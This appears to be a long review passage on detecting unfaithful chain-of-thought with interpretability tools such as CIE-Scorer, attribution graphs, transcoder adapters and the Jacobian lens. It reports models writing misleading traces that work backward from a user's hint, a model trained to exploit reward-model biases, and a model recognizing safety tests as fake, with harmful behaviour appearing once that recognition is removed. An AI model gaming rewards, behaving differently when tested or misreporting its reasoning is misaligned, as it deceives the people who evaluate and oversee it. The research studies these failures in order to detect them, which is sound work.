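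The GSM8K labels may also contain mistakes. In a check of about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, human annotators agreed with the larger model 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 between the annotators and the model and 0.42 between the annotators themselves. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, and the final datasets leave out steps after a first error, where most of the disagreements occurred. The check did not cover GSM8K, where the steps are in ordinary language and harder to judge.

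### Human labels for faithfulness

To train a detector of unfaithful traces, researchers need examples of them. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,183 traces from four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, for *FaithCoT-Bench*. The models answered 378 questions from LogicQA (logic problems), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AQuA (algebra) and HLE-Bio (very hard biomedical questions).

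Two experts read each question, trace and answer, without access to the model's internal activity, and decided whether the trace was faithful. According to the paper, a model's real reasoning path is unobservable, so it proposes visible signs as a substitute. One group of signs suggests post hoc reasoning, for instance when a trace elaborates on the chosen option and barely considers the others. The other group, which includes skipped steps, unexplained reversals and irrelevant arguments, suggests what the paper calls spurious reasoning chains.

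After the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve, they agreed closely, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.97. This agreement shows that they applied the same criteria, but not that the criteria detect unfaithfulness.

In one published example, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for any phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked the trace as unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation. Such a reversal is hard to find in the text, and even if there were one, it might accurately record a change in the model's reasoning.

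The criteria can also miss misleading traces. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a user's suggested answer to get a cosine of 0.8, then wrote down that plausible value and multiplied it correctly. A trace like that skips no steps and contradicts nothing, so annotators might well accept it. These labels are least reliable for smooth but misleading traces, where a graph would be most useful.

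The labels at least separate faithfulness from correctness. The annotators marked 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers (23%) as unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers (48%) as faithful. A detector of wrong answers would therefore predict these labels poorly.

### How CIE-Scorer compares two graphs

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues used these labels to train CIE-Scorer, a detector they released in May 2026. They expected a faithful trace to match the computation behind it more closely than an unfaithful one. CIE-Scorer builds one representation of the trace and another of the computation, then measures the distance between them.

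**Choosing tokens.** Graphing every token would take too long, so the method picks a few from each sentence. It first drops tokens the model was very certain about. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. It prioritizes the tokens with the largest effects, especially where the model was uncertain.

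For each sentence, the method traces an attribution graph back from the last selected token, using only features at the selected positions. A graph neural network, which takes graphs as input, then compresses each graph into one vector. These vectors form the "internal" side.

The method represents the trace, its "external" side, using the model's own internal vectors at layer 15. It averages these vectors over each sentence and passes the averages through a small network to make them comparable with the vectors from the circuits.

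**Measuring the distance.** Each side becomes a graph with one node per sentence. Every sentence has an arrow to the next, and arrows to later sentences are stronger if their vectors are similar. The method then calculates the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

$$d = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl} \left[(1-\alpha)\,\|x_i - y_k\|^2 + \alpha\,(a_{ij} - b_{kl})^2\right]$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the vector for sentence i in the first graph, and a<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of its arrow to sentence j. In the second graph, y<sub>k</sub> is the vector for sentence k, and b<sub>kl</sub> is the strength of its arrow to sentence l. The matching π determines how much of each sentence in one graph corresponds to each sentence in the other. The first term in the brackets penalizes matched sentences with different vectors, and the second penalizes matched pairs of sentences whose arrows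 differ in strength. The number α sets the balance between the two penalties, and the distance is the lowest total that any matching gives.

In an invented example with two sentences, each vector is a single number. The vectors are 0 and 1 on the internal side and 0 and 3 on the external side, and each graph has one arrow of strength 1 from the first sentence to the second. With α = 0.5, matching the sentences in order adds 0 for the arrows and 0.5 × (0 + 4)/2 = 1 for the vectors. Matching them in reverse gives a total of 2.75, because the vectors fit worse and the arrows point in opposite directions. The distance is the lower total, 1.

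The distance is a score learned from the annotators' verdicts, much as CRV learned from its judge's. Training adjusts both the graph neural network and the small network on the external side so that traces labeled "faithful" get small distances and those labeled "unfaithful" get distances above a set margin. A large distance therefore does not by itself mean that the trace misreports the computation.

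### Results beside models that read the trace

Shen, Tan and colleagues included a language model that reads the text, which Zhao and colleagues did not. They call this judge BiGGen, but its F1 scores are identical to those listed in the original benchmark for a judge that checks each step for errors. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unfaithful traces caught. The benchmark also included a judge that assesses whether the whole trace is faithful. The CIE-Scorer paper leaves out this second judge, but the table adds the judge's scores for Llama's traces.

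| Dataset | CIE-Scorer: accuracy / F1 | Step judge: accuracy / F1 | Whole-trace judge: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer beats the step judge on every set, but by less than five F1 points on three of them. It is slightly ahead of the whole-trace judge on TruthfulQA and HLE-Bio, five points ahead on AQuA and 17 points behind on LogicQA. The whole-trace judge reads only the question and the trace, but its average F1 is higher (73.6 against 71.2). On AQuA, it is also more accurate than CIE-Scorer (82.0%), although its F1 is lower. The paper can claim the best results on all four sets only because it leaves this judge out of the comparison.

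The paper reports its AQuA and HLE-Bio results inconsistently. The full method's scores for these two datasets are swapped between the main results and the ablation table, which shows how the method performs with parts removed, and one F1 score is 72.8 in the former but 72.2 in the latter. The table above uses the main results because they match the paper's stated gains over other methods. However, the paper's discussion of the ablations describes an especially large drop on AQuA, which fits the ablation table's headings. Only the researchers can settle which headings are right.

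The CIE-Scorer paper also seems to understate one baseline's accuracy by ten points. It reports 71.6% on AQuA for the test that inserts mistakes into a trace, while the benchmark paper reports 81.6%. If the benchmark paper's figure is right, this simple text-editing test is more accurate on AQuA than CIE-Scorer, though its F1 (66.7) is lower.

A detector that has learned almost nothing can also get a high F1 if most of the traces are unfaithful. On HLE-Bio, a method that follows the probability of the answer through the trace has an F1 of 76.2, but its agreement with the human labels is close to chance (kappa of about 0.05). CIE-Scorer's F1 of 79.7 is only 3.5 points higher, so it is less impressive than CIE-Scorer's 78.0% accuracy.

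The samples are small too. Each set has at most 100 questions, so Llama contributed at most about 100 traces per set, which the researchers had to split among training, validation and testing. Even with 100 test traces, an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The baseline scores come from the original benchmark, while CIE-Scorer's come from the traces left after training, so the comparison may not use the same traces.

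### What the distance compares

The external side of CIE-Scorer uses layer 15 vectors from the same network, on the same forward passes, as the features in the circuits. These vectors can contain a user's suggestion, a planned word or anything else the model represents at that point, whether or not the text mentions it. A hidden influence could therefore appear on both sides and leave the distance between them unchanged. A separate language model that had seen only the written sentences would give a cleaner representation of what a reader can learn from the trace. The method already uses such a model to choose tokens, but not for the comparison.

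The attribution graphs may also miss the most important influences, because they include only features at selected positions within the sentence. In the Saturn example, the colleague's remark is in the prompt, so the graph would not include the remark's features as sources. It could still include information that attention had already carried into the sentence, but it would not show the path back to the remark.

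The researchers tested several reduced versions of the method. Removing the graph neural network lowered accuracy by about 15% on average, which suggests that the circuits contribute something. But none of these versions used the layer-15 vectors alone, so it is unclear how much the circuits add to a classifier that could use those vectors directly.

Post hoc traces differed mainly in their vectors (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.22 for their connections), while spurious chains differed mainly in their connections (0.61, against 0.24 for their vectors). The training objective distinguished only faithful from unfaithful traces, so the method did not learn this contrast directly from the labels. But the contrast could come from incoherent writing alone, because annotators mark a chain as spurious when its sentences do not fit together, and the connections depend partly on how similar the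 sentences' vectors are.

Transfer was uneven here as well. When tested on LogicQA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA reached about 90% of the F1 score of one trained on LogicQA. For most combinations that involved AQuA, the figure was below 50%.

### The cost of graphing whole traces

Zhao and colleagues trained their transcoders on 32 Nvidia H200 processors. Their datasets contain about 291,000 steps, each with its own graph. If each graph takes one minute, a rough guess for a model of this size, a single processor would need about 200 days to make them all. The researchers say that CRV needs orders of magnitude more computing than methods that use outputs or internal vectors. It also graphs only one forward pass per step, so it doesn't examine 19 of the 20 passes in a 20-token step.

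CRV ran out of memory on LogicQA and HLE-Bio when Shen, Tan and colleagues ran it on whole traces with an 80-gigabyte processor. On the other two sets, CRV was trained on the faithfulness labels and had F1 scores of 66.7 and 62.8, below the step judge's. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and needed about half the memory. It was also 68% faster on TruthfulQA and 47% faster on AQuA.

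These savings make it possible to graph the short traces of an 8-billion-parameter model, but they are far too small for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per answer. The method could also miss a decisive influence at any token it skips.

### What independent ground truth would require

Shen, Wang and colleagues say that future work should use tools such as circuit analysis to check whether their visible signs match the model's actual decisions. CIE-Scorer, which has the same lead author, does the reverse and uses annotators' labels to test a form of circuit analysis. A detector that agrees with the annotators may have found unfaithful computation, or it may have learned to recognize writing that annotators distrust, and nobody can tell which is wrong when they disagree.

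A better label would come from an experiment on the model, such as a hint test applied to single steps. If removing a suggestion from the prompt changes a step, the suggestion helped cause that step, however convincing the text is.

The most informative test would use pairs of traces with the same wording but different causes. The user would suggest an answer in both, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing a suggestion. In one trace, the model would write a value only because of the suggestion. In the other, it would have written the same value anyway, as when Haiku took the square root of 64. A judge that reads only the trace would have to score both the same, so any detector that could tell them apart would be using information that isn't in the words.

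Small models offer another source of labels. Wang and colleagues could establish whether each of their three-layer transformers used the written step or skipped it, so graphs of those models could be checked against a known answer. But CRV transferred poorly from arithmetic expressions to word problems about arithmetic, so a detector that worked on small models would need new labels before anyone could trust it on a large one.

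## Which questions each explanation can answer

People who want to understand a model's answer usually have a specific question, such as whether a hint affected the answer or how the model arrived at a particular number. Traces and graphs each help with some of these questions and are almost useless for others.

| Question | Reasoning trace | Attribution graph | Test still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
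| Did a hint matter? | An acknowledgment, if the model writes one | A path from the hint, if researchers graph the token where it took effect | Remove the hint and run the model again |
| How did the model compute one token? | Earlier written results that it may have used | Features and paths within the forward pass | Suppress those features in the original model |
| Why did the model adopt a plan over many pages? | The stated reasons and their order | The causes of one token at a time | Remove passages and see whether the plan still appears |
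| Would the same process run on other prompts? | Similar wording at most | One prompt only | Make the same intervention on many new prompts |
| Why did the model attend here? | Nothing | Nothing, unless researchers add attention to the graph | Change the words that may have drawn attention |
| What kept a response from occurring? | Rejected options, if the model mentions them | Nothing, unless researchers add inactive features | Reactivate the suppressed features |

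Reading alone settles none of these questions, because a trace can omit what mattered and a graph describes a replacement model.

### Steps inside one token

Graphs are most useful when the model answers immediately and there is no trace to read. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin", and a direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin".

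The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer, so the model's answer depends on the intermediate step.

A graph can also separate two causes of the same behaviour. Another model in the study had learned to get higher scores from reward models, which grade answers during training, by matching their known biases. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When the researchers asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for reward-model biases promote this word only weakly, while features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, promote it more strongly. This suggests that training had also taught the model a direct habit of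 recommending chocolate.

When the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", even though the path from those features was weak in the graph. A weak path can decide the outcome when two answers are close, so edge sizes are not a substitute for an intervention.

### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but this is a rough impression and depends on which prompts they chose. They add that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

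They also report that an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours. The experiments to check it can take longer. If failed graphs took as long to read as successful ones, each success would take four to eight hours of reading. Someone who graphs a single suspicious token will therefore probably learn little from it.

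### Why the model attended to a word

Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". Earlier research on small models had already explained this behaviour by identifying induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current word and attend to the word after it. Here the current word is "Aunt", so they attend to "Sally".

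Haiku's graph has edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote "Sally", and to the output. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues concede that, on this example, their method could be considered a step backwards from older ones.

Suppose a prompt mentions both Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob, and a researcher edits only its last word. If the model writes "Sally" after "Aunt" and "Bob" after "Uncle", the last word determines which name it copies. This test doesn't require access to the network's internals, but it also doesn't identify the attention heads responsible.

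The multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War is harder. Its graph does not show why 1945 is right. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features marking the correct option direct attention to it, but they also mention that the model may tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use the tag to attend straight back to the letter. Reordering the options would show whether the model follows the year or the letter, but both mechanisms predict that it follows the year. Distinguishing them would require an experiment inside the network.

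To add attention to a graph, researchers have to explain the score that an attention head gives to each earlier position. Leaving out normalization and anything the features miss, the score is

$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\, W\, \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; \mathbf{f}_i^{T}\, W\, \mathbf{g}_j$$

Here x<sub>q</sub> is the vector at the current position, x<sub>k</sub> the vector at the earlier position, and W a fixed matrix for that head. The vectors f<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>j</sub> are the features at the two positions, with activations a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub>. Each term corresponds to one pair of features. In the Aunt Sally example, the important pair would be a feature for "Aunt" at the current position and a feature at "Sally" that represents "the previous word was Aunt".

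The number of feature pairs grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, and several heads may contribute. A large score also doesn't guarantee much attention, because attention depends on how that score compares with the scores of all the earlier positions.

In their review on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a later extension that adds attention to attribution graphs. It aims to show which attention heads carry an edge and why they attend where they do. Nobody had reproduced it on open models when they wrote, so most available tools still leave this information out.

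### Unusual inputs

In the attribution graph for the obfuscated request for a password-stealing program, error nodes obscure the source of the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the scrambled spelling is unlike the text they trained the transcoder on. This weakness is a serious problem for auditing a model, because attempts to get around its safeguards often use strange text.

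Text edits still work on such a prompt. A researcher could correct the spelling of one word at a time, or replace "passwords" with "invoices", and see when the model stops refusing. The results would identify the words that matter, but not how they lead to the refusal.

### Responses that did not happen

Lindsey and colleagues found that any conversation with the assistant activates "can't answer" features by default, so Haiku declines to answer unless something suppresses them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the familiar name suppresses these features. Because they are inactive, a standard graph does not show why Haiku answered instead of declining.

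The same mechanism can lead to invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that Haiku made up a paper by a particular author because it recognized the name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer. To explain this mistake, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off.

Researchers can add inactive features to a graph, but they first have to guess which of tens of millions matter. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts, as with Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", or switching off active features and looking for inactive ones that come on. Researchers can then test a candidate directly. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, could make the model act as if it knew things it did not, or the reverse, by changing the features for known and unknown answers.

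A trace can help here if the model writes down the options it rejects. The Saturn trace never mentions Jupiter, so it doesn't explain why the model didn't choose Jupiter.

### The same process on other prompts

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, a log of what a program did on one input. The graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. A reasoning trace has the same limitation, because two traces can use similar wording for different computations.

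*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) extends the Dallas question to all 50 US states, using the open model Gemma 2 2B. The paper's software measures how each feature in a graph responds to a few short test prompts and groups features by their responses. For example, one feature was active on "is" in the original prompt. In the test prompts it was active on various small words just before "capital", so the software labelled it as promoting "capital".

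For each ordered pair of states, the researchers suppressed groups of features from one state's graph and amplified the matching groups from the other's. They did the same for three other topics:

| Question | Pairs tested | Switched to the target answer | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
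| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The test is lenient because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair and counted the best result. But they also searched for the best result with random features, using the same number per layer. Attention patterns were free to change, unlike in many earlier experiments, so frozen attention cannot explain the effect.

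The results suggest that the model uses an intermediate step for many states, and that success on one kind of question predicts little about success on another. The low rate for painters does not prove that the model finds those names by a different process. The researchers found that some state capitals were poor targets, probably because the model rarely named them even without an intervention. The same could be true of some painters.

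### Joining the graphs of a long trace

Explaining every token of a 5,000-token trace would take 5,000 graphs. A processor would need about 83 hours to draw them at one minute per graph, while a person who spent two hours reading each one would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

There is also no agreed way to join graphs from different passes. Within one graph, researchers can multiply shares along a path because the frozen model is linear. Between passes, the model picks one token and discards the scores of the others. Suppose the colleague's remark adds 0.5 to the score of "Saturn" at some point in the trace, and the model always picks the token with the highest score. The edge has the same weight whether "Saturn" would otherwise be 0.3 or 0.8 behind "Jupiter", but the remark changes the token, and everything that follows from it, only in the first case.

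Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list extending attribution graphs to thousands of tokens as an open problem. They do not know whether a few positions would dominate such graphs or the computation would be spread over many.

For a plan that develops over many pages, it is more practical to start with the written reasoning. Researchers can cut the reasoning off before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then do the same with the sentence left in. If the plan appears in 20 continuations without the sentence and 80 with it, the sentence makes the plan more likely, and it may be worth making a few attribution graphs of the sentence's tokens.

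Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, tried to join the graphs automatically. Their software starts with the graph of the final answer token. If that graph leads back to a token the model wrote earlier, the software graphs that token too, and continues until only words from the question are left. It then merges the graphs into one.

In one example, Qwen3-0.6B gives the answer 14. The merged graph traces the numbers 30 and 28 in the reasoning back to the question, where the model copied them from. It traces the "1" in "14" back to the equals sign, which explains why a number comes next but not why that number starts with 1.

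The merged graph records whether a connection exists but not its strength, so a token that supplied 90% of another token's input looks the same as one that supplied 2%. The graph therefore shows where an influence could have travelled, but not how much of it reached the answer.

Dai and colleagues do use the weights in a second step, where they add up each connection's weight across a dataset and rescale the totals so that frequent or strong connections stand out. Each node represents a token at a particular layer. For Qwen3-0.6B, the period at layer 22 contributed strongly in all four datasets they combined, "Adding" appeared in both sets of arithmetic problems, and "B" at layer 18 appeared only in a multiple-choice set.

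Patterns like these could reveal processes that recur across prompts, which a single graph cannot show. Some of the patterns may just reflect how common a token is, since nearly every written solution contains periods. Dai and colleagues report that disturbing the most central nodes changed the models' reasoning, so at least some of these nodes matter, but that does not show that the connections between them are right. The method is also slow, taking between half an hour and three hours per sample on an Nvidia H200 processor for models with at most 8 billion parameters.

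### Graphing only what reasoning training changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, made the problem smaller by leaving out everything the model could do before its reasoning training. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version that later learned from the outputs of a reasoning model. An ordinary transcoder reproduces the whole output of an MLP. A transcoder adapter T reproduces only the difference between the two models:

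$$\text{MLP}_{base}(\mathbf{x}) + T(\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{MLP}_{reasoning}(\mathbf{x})$$

If one number in the base MLP's output is 5.0 and the same number in the reasoning model's is 5.3, the adapter only has to add 0.3. Each of the 28 layers has an adapter with 8,192 features, and the attention layers come from the reasoning model.

The researchers trained the adapters on 50,000 reasoning transcripts. The training loss compares both the final predictions and the internal values with those of the reasoning model. It also includes a "bridging" term, which measures whether the final prediction stays the same when the output of one model's early layers is passed to the remaining layers of the other. This term discourages later layers from correcting the mistakes of earlier ones. Without it, the internal values still matched well, but predictions got much worse when the researchers mixed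 layers from the two models.

The table shows how often each version's most likely next token matches the reasoning model's, on text the reasoning model wrote.

| Version | Same top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60.8% |
| Reasoning model with the base model's MLPs | 71.5% |
| With adapters averaging 0.1 active features per layer | 86.4% |
| With adapters averaging 10 active features per layer | 90.8% |
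| With MLPs retrained directly, without a sparsity limit | 91.5% |

These rates are not comparable with the 50% for Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder, because the text includes easy tokens and the base model's MLPs still do most of the computation. The last row is a more useful comparison, and it suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from the training data, not the adapters. On reasoning benchmarks, the versions with adapters wrote answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy.

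A language model classified a sample of 7,000 features. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and only 8.6% related to behaviour typical of reasoning models. Training may therefore have added more subject knowledge than reasoning habits, though Hu and colleagues call the classification rough.

They then used attribution graphs to find out what makes the model write "Wait" and similar words of hesitation, and identified about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the answers by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its answers but lowered accuracy slightly.

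These results show that the model often does just as well without the hesitation, although a reader of a trace might take "Wait" as a sign that the model found a problem and that the check improved its answer. The experiment also avoids the problem of joining graphs, because the researchers removed the features for the whole answer and measured the effect on the finished text.

Adapters cannot explain a computation that the base model could already do, since its MLPs remain unanalysed. They also do not capture the changes that training made to attention. The model showed little sign of reasoning with those changes alone, but the adapters were never run without them, so the attention changes may still be necessary.

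### What the text may never contain

A model can leave out of its trace something it could have written, while other parts of its computation may be hard to put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in Anthropic's models by looking for the internal representations that a model could talk about, whether or not it does.

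Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model writes now or later. For each layer ℓ, they average this effect:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{final,\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h<sub>final,t'</sub> is the same at the last layer, at position t or later. The average covers 1,000 prompts. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

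Averaging separates directions that raise a word's score in general from those that raise it only in a special context. If a direction raises the score of "rabbit" by 2 in ten of the 1,000 prompts and has no effect in the rest, its average effect is only 0.02. A direction that raises the score by 0.3 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.3, so it counts for much more.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five, but the lens also showed the words "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the test as artificial. Removing the representations of these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. Someone reading a trace that never mentions the test would have no warning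 of this.

The lens picks out only a minority of the model's features. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the remaining processing to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture while they read. Asking a model for a fuller trace might bring out more of what it can put into words, but probably not this remaining processing. In principle, attribution graphs are not limited to what the model can put into words, because a transcoder feature does not have to correspond to a word.

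The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A word on the list shows only what a vector tends to make the model say on average. To find out whether the concept affected a particular answer, researchers have to change it, for example by replacing it with another concept and letting the model continue.

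The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and the evidence about what a trace can omit does not depend on whether it does.

### Access, cost and skill

Anyone who can send prompts to a model and read its trace can run a hint test. Repeating the test 100 times costs only as much as generating the extra text. The tester has to design the comparison carefully but doesn't need to know anything about the network.

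An attribution graph requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot draw one for a closed model. It also requires a transcoder trained for that model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor, even for a model with 2 billion parameters. Storage can be a bigger obstacle than computing. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that recording the internal values of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes.

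For a few small open models, other people have already done this work. Neuronpedia generates the graphs on its own servers, and its users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the review. Anyone with a web browser can therefore study how Gemma 2 2B answers the Dallas question, but outside auditors cannot do this for the commercial models that most people use.

Reading the graph takes the most skill. A short factual prompt to Gemma 2 2B gives between 600 and 5,000 features, according to Birardi and Paulo. Their automatic grouping could save some of this labour. For the Dallas prompt, it put 458 features into eight groups, while a human expert had put 21 features into five. The researchers then used each set of groups to try to switch the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin", which worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human ones. A post about the method, *Automated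 Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, does not claim that it would work on long reasoning traces.

### Using a trace to decide what to graph

Text takes much less work to study than graphs, so it makes sense to start there and use graphs for questions the text doesn't answer. The adapter study started with the word "Wait" in a trace, used graphs to find features that might produce it, and then removed those features to test whether they did. The analysis of the cosine problem also started with something visible in the text, a user's suggested answer that might have affected the model's working.

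For the Saturn trace, the procedure could run as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. The researchers run the prompt 100 times with the colleague's remark and 100 times without it. The argument about flattening appears in 70 traces with the remark and in 10 without it, so the remark makes the argument more likely.
2. They compare the model's token probabilities with and without the remark along the original trace. The largest difference comes just before the word "flattens", so they graph that token.
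3. The graph suggests that the remark activates features for Saturn, which then promote a property that Saturn is known for. A rival explanation is that the remark only makes the model less careful, and that it would then accept a weak argument for any planet.
4. They suppress the Saturn features in the original model at that point and leave the remark in the prompt. If the graph is right, the flattening argument should become rarer. They choose the layers and the strength in advance and repeat the test with random features for comparison.
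5. They change the colleague's suggestion to Neptune. If the same process is at work, the model should start to look for arguments that favour Neptune. If the remark only made it careless, the arguments should not follow the suggestion so closely.

Researchers can also start with a graph when they do not know what cause to look for, which is how Lindsey and colleagues came across the plan behind Haiku's rhyme. They can then often use text edits to test the idea they got from the graph on many more prompts than they could graph.

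A graph can also fail at the third step, for example if most of its nodes are error nodes. The researchers would still know from the first step that the remark changed the argument. To investigate how, they could train a probe to detect "Saturn" in the model's internal vectors before the word appears, then use activation patching to test whether the argument depends on what the probe detects.
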